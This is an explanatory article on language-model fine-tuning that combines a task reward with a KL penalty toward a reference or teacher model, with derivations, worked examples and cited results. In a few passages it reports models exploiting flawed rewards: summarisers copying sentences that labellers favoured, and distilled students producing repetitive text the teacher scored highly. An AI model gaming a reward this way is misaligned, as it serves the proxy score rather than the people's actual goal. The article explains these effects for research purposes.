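# Combining task reward with a penalty for diverging from a teacher or reference model in language model fine-tuning

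## The two training signals and the models involved

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already exists, usually to make it better at some task or more useful to the people who talk to it. One common method gives the model a score for each answer and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Another trains it to match the word-by-word probabilities of a second model. Many training runs do both at once. They maximise a task reward and subtract a penalty that grows as the model diverges from some other model, so that the quantity to maximise is

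reward − β × divergence

where β is a weight that whoever runs the training chooses. A larger β holds the model closer to the other one, and at β = 0 only the reward counts.

### The policy and how an update changes it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt (a question or instruction), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its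 actions are tokens.

A policy-gradient update starts with a response that the policy has just generated and a score for it. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would make the sampled tokens more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the score. A negative score reverses the direction. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the sampled token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens. The method needs no example answer to copy and can use any scoring procedure that returns a number.

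Multiplying by the raw score works poorly, though. If every score is between 0 and 1, the update makes nearly every response the policy samples more likely, and only raises the bad ones by less. Practitioners therefore multiply by the advantage, which is how much better a response (or a single token) did than the policy's average. The update then makes above-average responses or tokens more likely and below-average ones less likely. The average is awkward to estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work, trains a second network to estimate it, typically about as large as the policy.

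*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that needs less compute. The policy answers the same prompt several times, 64 in that work. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. If two of eight responses earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the two successful responses has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

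### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. The team fitted the reward model so that the difference between its scores for two responses gives the log odds that a labeller prefers the first. The reward model can then score millions of new responses with no further human work.

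Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with a language model that acts as a judge. The judge's instructions can be very short. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the judge receives a conversation and two candidate replies, and is instructed to choose by one named principle, ignore the replies' other qualities, and answer only A or B. Such choices can train a reward model just as human choices do, or a judge's score can serve directly as the reward.

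The third source is an automatic checker, which compares a final answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on code. Its output is usually called a verifiable reward. In *KDRL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a mathematics checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on preferences often relies on a stand-in for the true objective and on noisier data. A checker avoids most of these problems, but it works only when the answer can be checked, and it usually ignores the reasoning behind the answer.

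### The anchor and the KL divergence

The penalty compares the policy with an anchor, which can be either a reference model or a teacher. A reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the policy's own starting point. A teacher is a model whose token probabilities the policy is trained to match, and the policy is then called the student. Xu and colleagues, for instance, paired a student of 1.5 billion parameters with a teacher of 7 billion. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by function, with a reference penalty limiting how far the policy moves and a teacher supplying a target for its behaviour. When the reference is the policy's starting point, the divergence from it starts at zero and grows during training, whereas the divergence from a teacher starts high and falls.

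The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single position in the text it is

KL(policy ‖ anchor) = Σ policy's probability × ln(policy's probability ÷ anchor's probability)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no":

| Token | Policy's probability | Anchor's probability | Log-ratio, ln(anchor ÷ policy) |
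| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.405 |
| no | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.386 |

The policy outputs "yes" nine times in ten, so the average log-ratio over its own samples is 0.9 × (−0.405) + 0.1 × 1.386 = −0.226. Flipping the sign gives a KL divergence of 0.226 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the two columns of probabilities were identical, every log-ratio and the divergence would be zero. This divergence is called the reverse KL because it averages over the policy's samples. The forward KL averages over the anchor's samples instead, which here gives 0.6 × (−0.405) + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.311 nats. RLHF and RLAIF typically use the reverse KL.

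At 0.226 nats per token, a 100-token response accumulates 22.6 nats, and a β of 0.01 would lower its reward by 0.226 on average. When reading papers, it matters whether a figure is the total for the whole response, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, or the average per token, as in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023).

When the anchor is a teacher, the divergence can train the student without a task reward. On-policy distillation does this on responses the student has just generated, whereas off-policy training uses answers the teacher wrote. In the procedure described in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student writes a response, and one pass of the teacher over that text gives the probability the teacher would have assigned to each token. The log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's then serves as the advantage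 in a policy-gradient update, which raises the probability of tokens the teacher rates as likelier than the student does and lowers the probability of the rest. In code that already has a penalty for diverging from a reference model, this can be a one-line change that replaces the reference with the teacher.

### Exploration and exploitation

A policy trained on its own samples learns only from the responses it generates. It explores when it tries responses whose value is still unknown, and exploits when it concentrates probability on responses already known to score well. Language models explore mostly through random token sampling, so how widely they explore depends on how spread out the token probabilities are, which is called entropy. Reward updates exploit by making high-scoring responses more likely, which tends to reduce entropy and therefore exploration.

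If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and GRPO draws 16 responses per prompt, about 98 groups in 100 will contain no correct response, and the policy will learn nothing from the reward on those groups. A penalty for diverging from either a reference model or a teacher may help. Ziegler and colleagues list "entropy bonus" among the purposes of their reference penalty, because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few responses. A teacher's probabilities still supply a signal when every attempt has failed, and can steer the student toward steps it rarely takes. But Song and Zheng note that if the update scores only the tokens the student sampled, a token the student almost never samples receives little direct correction, no matter how much probability the teacher gives it.

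### What each signal lacks

An outcome reward arrives once per response. Thinking Machines gives the example of a student that answers a maths question with "21", which is wrong. The update makes that whole attempt less likely, but nothing in the score shows whether the student took the operations in the wrong order or slipped in the arithmetic. This sparsity costs a good deal of computing. In figures that Thinking Machines cites from the Qwen3 technical report, reinforcement learning raised a model from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. (That comparison takes for granted that a strong teacher is available.)

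The reward can also be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a reward model learns the inconsistencies in its data. Shortcuts are a worse problem than noise. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles and found that they mostly copied whole sentences. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. The training succeeded on the reward it was given, and the reference penalty, which was applied throughout, did not prevent the copying.

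A teacher, by contrast, provides a number at every token, but that number measures how probable the token is under the teacher, not whether the token is correct. Thinking Machines shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties usefully fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but the wrong final answer drew no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

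Thinking Machines describes the reverse KL as "unhackable" in the sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported that small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave high scores. I don't think these statements conflict, because after several repetitions the teacher does assign high probability to another one.

 

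Matching a teacher also limits what the student can learn. The divergence is smallest when the student behaves exactly as the teacher does, so this term does not reward the student for surpassing the teacher. A task reward does not have this limit, which is the main argument for using both. Xu and colleagues tested the combination on a 1.5-billion-parameter student that initially averaged 51.4% across six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO alone raised the average to 54.6%, on-policy distillation alone to 56.1%, and the two together to 56.8%. The gain over distillation alone is only 0.7 percentage points and comes from one small model.

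### Two lines of descent

The penalty for diverging from a reference model is the older idea. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) kept one copy of a trained network fixed and penalised a second copy for diverging from it. They also rewarded the second copy for, among other things, following the rules of music theory. They used the method to generate melodies and drug-like molecules, and considered neither the data nor the reward a perfect measure of success. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, with a reward learned from human choices. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

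In 2023, Gu et al. and Agarwal et al. developed distillation on the student's own samples. Agarwal et al. also proposed a weighted sum of task reward and divergence from a teacher, and tried it with AI feedback to reduce hallucination. In 2025, Xu et al. added a teacher term to GRPO with a verifiable reward. In 2026, Song and Zheng surveyed more than two dozen ways of combining the signals. Some methods apply both signals jointly, some limit which responses or tokens the teacher influences, and some use the signals in turn. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) formally relates reverse-KL distillation to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

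## What the combined objective asks for

For any reward and any positive penalty weight β, one formula gives the policy that best trades reward against divergence from the reference model. It shows how much more reward an output needs to offset a lower probability under the reference model. The formula also applies when a teacher replaces the reference model or when both are used together. Real training runs only partly approach this optimal policy.

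### Deriving the optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to a particular prompt, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

J = E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward over the policy's own responses. Both terms are averages over those responses, so they combine into a single sum:

J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

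The KL here is between distributions over whole responses. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this KL equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs over responses sampled from the policy.

Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, find the maximum by a standard argument. Imagine moving a little probability from one response to another. At the maximum no such move raises J, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Differentiating J gives that worth:

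r(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) − β = the same constant for every y

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β), times a factor that is the same for all responses. Since the probabilities must sum to one, that factor is 1 ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) over all responses. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

In words, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted toward high-reward responses. Putting this back into J shows how far any other policy falls short, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

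J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only best policy, its score is β × ln Z, and maximising J is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from π*.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.25, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, e² (7.4) and e⁴ (54.6). The results are 0.70, 1.85 and 2.73, and dividing them by their sum, 5.28, gives new probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

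| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 1) | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.8 | 0.70 |

The ratio of two responses' probabilities is easiest to reason about, because Z cancels. It equals their ratio under the reference model times exp(reward gap ÷ β). Under the reference model, A is 14 times as likely as C, but C's reward is higher by 1, so the two become equally likely at β = 1 ÷ ln 14, or 0.38. In general, a reward gap of β × ln 10 offsets a tenfold difference in probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, that gap is 0.23.

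Only r ÷ β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β copied from another project therefore means little unless the rewards have the same scale. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels against Z. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as its benchmark for judging diversity.

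If a response has zero probability under the reference model, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models seldom assign exactly zero, but a very small probability has almost the same effect. If C had started at a probability of one in a billion, it would still be about 32,000 times less likely than A at β = 0.1.

As β grows, the optimum approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-reward responses, in the proportions the reference model gave them. In the example, C is the only such response, so the KL approaches −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. The last row of the table is already near this limit.

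The tilt compounds if the optimum of each run replaces the anchor and training starts again. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, shows that m such replacements have the same effect as dividing β by m + 1. Three replacements at β = 1 would give the β = 0.25 row of the table.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(r ÷ β) is the evidence, and π* is the revised belief, which training tries to approximate. Under this interpretation, the penalty helps define the target as well as limiting reward maximisation. Without it, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring responses, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. The interpretation also distinguishes between choosing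 a bad target and failing to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### What the optimum means for each token

The best probability for a token depends on what can follow it. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) derives that this probability is proportional to the reference model's probability for the token multiplied by exp(Q ÷ β). Q is the value of choosing that token and continuing optimally, counting all later rewards and penalties.

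Suppose A and C both begin with "So" and B begins with "Let". The reference model starts with "So" 75% of the time. These responses earn only 0.07 on average under the reference model, but the optimal policy at β = 0.25 makes C more likely after the first token, which raises Q for "So" to 0.38. For "Let", Q is 0.5. The tilt lowers the probability of "So" from 75% to 65%, which matches the 13% for A plus the 52% for C in the table.

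Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the case in which the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the response. The optimum then raises the reference model's response probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them, so β = 1 squares them before rescaling. They prove that applying the same power to each next-token distribution separately generally gives a different result, because the correct adjustment depends on how spread out the possible continuations of each token are.

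### A teacher as the anchor

Nothing in the derivation requires the anchor to be the policy's starting point. Replacing the reference model with a teacher π_T gives the reward-tilted teacher:

π*(y) = π_T(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z now sums over the teacher's probabilities. Yu and colleagues prove that this policy scores at least as well as the teacher on the combined objective. The teacher has no divergence from itself, so its score is its average reward, E_T[r]. The optimum's score is β × ln Z, and Z is the teacher's average of exp(r ÷ β). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

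β × ln E_T[exp(r ÷ β)] ≥ β × E_T[r ÷ β] = E_T[r]

The two sides are equal only if every response the teacher can produce earns the same reward. With the example's reference model as the teacher, the teacher scores 0.175, and the three optima score 0.22, 0.42 and 0.70. The tilted teacher's average reward is also at least as high as the teacher's, because the tilted teacher's score is its average reward minus a penalty.

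This guarantee applies only to the reward used in the run, so if that reward is faulty, the model is guaranteed to improve only on the faulty reward. Yu and colleagues' experiments do not test the formula with a checker, because their method has no explicit reward. It trains the student to favour the teacher's responses over its own.

Suppose the checker returns 1 or 0 and the anchor answers correctly with probability p. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p ÷ (1 − p), by exp(1 ÷ β). The choice of anchor therefore matters a lot on hard problems. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is 54.6. If the anchor is a reference model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the optimum solves it 5% of the time. If the anchor is a teacher that solves it three times in ten, the optimum solves it 96% of the time. Zhang also points out that, in this idealised setting, the tilt doesn't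 change the teacher's relative probabilities among correct responses or among incorrect ones.

### Two anchors at once

A run can also penalise divergence from a teacher and a reference model at the same time:

J = E[r] − β1 × KL(π ‖ π_T) − β2 × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both penalties average logarithms over the same policy samples, so they add up to

(β1 + β2) × E[ln π − w × ln π_T − (1 − w) × ln π_ref], with w = β1 ÷ (β1 + β2)

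The last two terms together are the logarithm of π_T^w × π_ref^(1−w), which is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. Once rescaled to sum to one, this mean acts as a single anchor with weight β1 + β2. The optimum is therefore proportional to

π_T(y)^w × π_ref(y)^(1−w) × exp(r(y) ÷ (β1 + β2))

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this for any number of anchors. Earlier work optimised a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a harmonic mean instead.

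Here is the three-response example again, with a teacher that favours C:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Teacher | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Optimum, β1 = β2 = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Because the penalty weights add, a second penalty weakens the reward's influence even when the teacher and reference model agree. With only a reference penalty weight of 0.25, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the probability ratio between two responses by 54.6. Adding a teacher penalty with a weight of 0.25 reduces that factor to 7.4. When a teacher is added to an existing run, splitting the old weight between the two penalties preserves the reward's influence.

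The geometric mean also lets either anchor nearly rule out a response on its own. A response with zero probability under either model has zero probability at the optimum. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.05 but the teacher gives it 10⁻¹². At equal weights the geometric mean is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ before rescaling, and with β1 + β2 = 1 a reward of 1 multiplies that by only 2.7. A teacher that almost never uses a correct approach can therefore suppress it, even if the reference model uses it fairly often.

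Nicolicioiu and colleagues analyze a case with no task reward, in which the student is trained to stay close to two models. One is the teacher, which is the base model with a correct solution added to its prompt. The other is the base model without that solution, and a penalty of weight β keeps the student near it. The optimal student's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities times exp(r/(1 + β)), where r is the average log-ratio of teacher to base and fills the role of a reward.

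### Distillation as reward maximisation

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that reverse-KL distillation always has this form. Matching a teacher means maximising −KL(π ‖ π_T), which is the student's average of ln π_T − ln π. Now take any third model, π_3, and subtract ln π_3 from both logarithms. The difference between them does not change:

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[ln(π_T ÷ π_3)] − KL(π ‖ π_3)

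The right-hand side is a reward minus a KL penalty with β = 1. The reward is the teacher's log-ratio to the third model, π_3, which is also the anchor for the penalty. So matching a teacher is the same as maximising this reward with an equally weighted penalty for diverging from π_3. *An RL View of OPD* adds the condition that the teacher and the third model must give positive probability to every token the student can produce. The closed-form optimum gives the same result, since π_3 × exp(ln(π_T ÷ π_3)) = π_T.

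If the teacher was fine-tuned from the third model, the log-ratio is the teacher's implicit reward, meaning the reward that would have produced that fine-tuning. In the example, the β = 0.25 optimum can serve as a teacher trained from the reference model by reinforcement learning. Its log-ratio is 2.34 for C and −1.66 for A. The gap of 4.0 is the true reward gap of 1 divided by 0.25, so the log-ratio recovers the original reward up to scale and an additive constant. The log-ratio also splits into a value for each token. If the third model is unrelated to the teacher, the identity still holds, but Yang and colleagues expect a noisier reward because the log-ratio also reflects differences in the two models' knowledge and capacity.

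The third model drops out only when the weights are equal. If the implicit reward has weight λ and the penalty has weight 1 (equivalent to β = 1/λ), the optimum is proportional to

π_T(y)^λ × π_3(y)^(1−λ)

as *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) also derives for a single token position. With λ between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the two models. With λ above 1, it overshoots the teacher, raising further whatever the teacher makes more likely than the third model does. For the teacher and reference model in the second table, λ = 1.25 gives 0.04, 0.21 and 0.75, so C rises above the teacher's own 0.60. Yang and colleagues found that a modest overshoot can improve on the teacher.

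The identity still works when the run has a task reward as well. Reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_T) is equal to

E[r + β × ln(π_T ÷ π_ref)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A run with a teacher and no explicit reference penalty is thus equivalent to one with a reference penalty and an extra reward at every token. Adding a separate reference penalty increases the weight on an existing constraint.

### Where real runs depart from the formula

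Most runs stop long before the optimum. Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty (β = 0). The optimal policy in that setting always answers correctly on every problem it can ever solve, but after 100 updates training accuracy had risen only from 59.6% to 68.3%. Those updates used 6,400 prompts, fewer than half the 14,684 available problems. A policy that starts at the reference model and stops early will remain near it whatever β is, so a low final KL does not prove that the penalty kept it there.

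The shortfall from the best score, β × KL(π ‖ π*), is a natural measure of progress, but it is hard to compute because it depends on Z, a sum over every possible response. Sampling from the reference model gives an estimate of Z, but a poor one when the best responses are rare. In the example at β = 0.1, C contributes 97% of Z, but eight samples from the reference model have a 66% chance of not including it. The same problem occurs in GRPO training when a group contains no correct response.

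The derivation also treats the reward as known. With a learned reward model, an error of 0.2 in one response's reward changes its odds by a factor of 1.2 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* bounds the resulting loss in J. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, and it grows as β falls.

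Limited capacity is another obstacle. The derivation lets every response's probability vary freely, but a network has one set of parameters for all prompts, and changing them for one response alters many others. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. This is probably most serious when the student is much smaller than its teacher.

The usual training code doesn't follow the exact gradient of J either. For the divergence term, the exact gradient credits each token with its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. Yang and colleagues report that current practice is to keep only the token's own log-ratio. A token that is likely under the teacher can therefore go unpenalized for leading to text that is very unlikely under the teacher.

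GRPO introduces a further distortion by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, this division has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The multiplier is 0.5 when half the responses succeed and 0.12 when one in 64 does. The same nominal β therefore restrains the policy about a quarter as much on the harder prompt, and the restraint changes as the policy's success rate changes.

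## Choosing the model to stay close to

The formula for the optimal policy holds for any anchor, so the choice depends on what each candidate would preserve or teach and how much compute it needs. Every anchor must assign probabilities to the tokens the policy has written. This takes one forward pass, which is much faster than generating the text because a model can process finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports mathematics runs on eight GPUs in which generating responses took 7.4 seconds and the policy update took 0.06 seconds. A forward pass by an anchor of the same size should take less time than the update, which also needs a backward pass.

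Memory is often the tighter limit. A frozen model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If training changes only a small add-on to the network (a LoRA adapter), switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so the run needs no second copy.

The anchor must also use the same tokenizer as the policy so that their token probabilities can be compared. The training program must be able to read the anchor's probabilities, which rules out a model whose provider returns only text. An earlier version of the policy meets both conditions automatically, but an outside teacher may not.

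### The supervised starting model

In RLHF, the policy usually starts as a model already fine-tuned on example answers. The best argument for using that model as the reference is that the penalty then keeps the policy producing text on which the reward model is most reliable. The responses that people compared to train the reward model usually came from this starting model, so the reward model is most reliable on similar text.

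This argument is weaker when a checker supplies the reward, because a checker that compares final answers works equally well on unfamiliar text. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty. In their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one. At 1.5 billion parameters the gap was only half a point. They did not tune β for these runs, so a better-chosen value might have lowered the scores less.

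### A refreshed copy of the policy

A fixed reference can hold back long training runs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), training with verifiable rewards tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty eventually outweighs the reward. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser at the same time.

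In the ideal case, as Zhang showed, such resets amount to lowering β. If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the previous reference's probabilities by exp(r ÷ β), apart from rescaling. After k rounds from a starting model π₀, the result is

πₖ ∝ π₀ × exp(k × r ÷ β) = π₀ × exp(r ÷ (β ÷ k))

This is the optimum of a single run anchored to π₀ with weight β ÷ k.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judges and supplied the "true" reward. It also labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and the policy was trained only on the smaller model's scores. One run of a 1-billion-parameter policy kept a fixed reference at β = 0.06. Another used β = 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps, so its equivalent weight was also 0.06 after five rounds. The paper compares the runs at step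 1,200, after six rounds, when the equivalent weight was 0.05. The two runs earned similar scores from the small reward model, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets earned a significantly higher true reward.

The true reward model also judged each policy's summaries against reference summaries. These are the win rates, with β tuned for each method:

| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
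| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference worked better than using a smaller β, which suggests that resets do more than relieve an overgrown penalty. It also worked better than keeping the original reference and lowering β to β ÷ i in round i, although that schedule improved on a constant β. Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that late in each round, after the reward levels off, the policy settles in a region where small parameter changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. The next round starts from this region and stays near it. Resetting too early would lose this benefit. Rounds of 400 steps gave a better trade-off than rounds of 200 but took too much computing.

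The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where a GPT-4.1 Nano judge supplied the preferences. Models trained with resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for those trained with a fixed reference. Resets are worth trying but are not a safe default. They also need a larger β. For the summarisation runs with Pythia 1B, the search covered 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without. Resets also remove the limit on total drift, since any flaw the policy has at a reset becomes part of the new reference.

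A moving average refreshes the anchor gradually. After every update, the program sets

anchor ← (1 − α) × anchor + α × policy

for every parameter. At α = 5%, ten updates replace 40% of the anchor. Like a reset reference, it needs memory for only one extra model.

### A larger teacher

A teacher can supply skills that the student lacks. Thinking Machines measured how much computation this takes, using an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher-written answers. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from the earlier gains, Thinking Machines estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need about 2 million answers to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation needs a ninth as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning if the answers already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still has to write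 them.

Those figures are for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the actual run used an 8-billion-parameter teacher because it worked slightly better. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then distilled the trained model back into the original base model. The base model matched it in fewer than 10 updates.

A stronger model can also fail as a teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. One was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the other was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same series. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists AIME 2024 scores of 28.5% for the student, 51.3% for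 JustRL and 56.7% for the 7B model. The student closed more than 80% of the gap when JustRL was its teacher, but did not improve at all when the 7B model was.

Li and colleagues then used JustRL as the student. Distilling it from R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it was before reinforcement learning, erased nearly all its gains from that training. Distilling it from R1-Distill-7B, which scores higher than JustRL, lowered its score to about the same level. They infer that the two R1-Distill models, despite their difference in size, give nearly the same next-token probabilities on the student's text, so the larger one had nothing new to teach it.

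A second condition is that the student and teacher reason in similar ways. Li and colleagues measured this by the overlap between the models' lists of most likely next tokens. The overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in successful runs but stayed flat in the failed run. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and two 4-billion-parameter teachers of similar ability, the teacher with more initial overlap produced the better student. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the other teacher's responses before distillation raised the overlap and the final accuracy. The comparison run had no equivalent extra training, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.

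A short trial run that tracks overlap is more informative than a benchmark score or a test of whether the teacher can recognise good answers. Given one correct and one incorrect response from the student, the average log-ratio favoured the correct one 73% of the time under JustRL and 75% under the 7B model that failed, so the recognition test would not have ruled out the 7B model.

Long responses cause another problem, because the teacher has to continue from text it would not have written. When Li and colleagues let the teacher take over after 1,000 tokens of a student's response, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. Training worked best with responses capped at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and runs with caps of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens became unstable late in training.

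A weaker teacher can make the student worse. When Feng and colleagues distilled JustRL-1.5B into R1-Distill-7B, the student's AIME score fell from 56.7% to about 50%. They avoided this drop by training the student on the teacher's implicit reward, measured against an earlier checkpoint of the teacher.

### An earlier version, to restore lost skills

Fine-tuning on new material often damages skills the model already had. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts:

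| Model | Questions about company documents | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction following without sacrificing the new knowledge. No mixture of documents and chat had fully preserved instruction following, nor had training only an adapter. The teacher requires few extra resources because it is a saved checkpoint with the same vocabulary and size as the student.

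The same operation erased JustRL's gains. The prompts probably explain the different results. Li and colleagues used mathematics problems, the area where JustRL had improved, while Thinking Machines used chat prompts unrelated to the company documents. An earlier checkpoint pulls the student back to its old behaviour on whatever prompts the run uses, so those prompts should exercise the lost skill and avoid the new one.

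### Several experts merged into one student

Developers often train separate expert models for areas such as coding and general knowledge and then combine them. The simplest way is to average their weights, but the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns of a see-saw effect, in which improving one area degrades another. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student answers each prompt and the expert for that area scores the answer. The report describes a student with five such teachers. Only one expert scores each response, so extra teachers add little computation, though the system still has to store them all. Using one expert per response also avoids a problem with taking the geometric mean of two anchors, where either model can nearly rule out a response.

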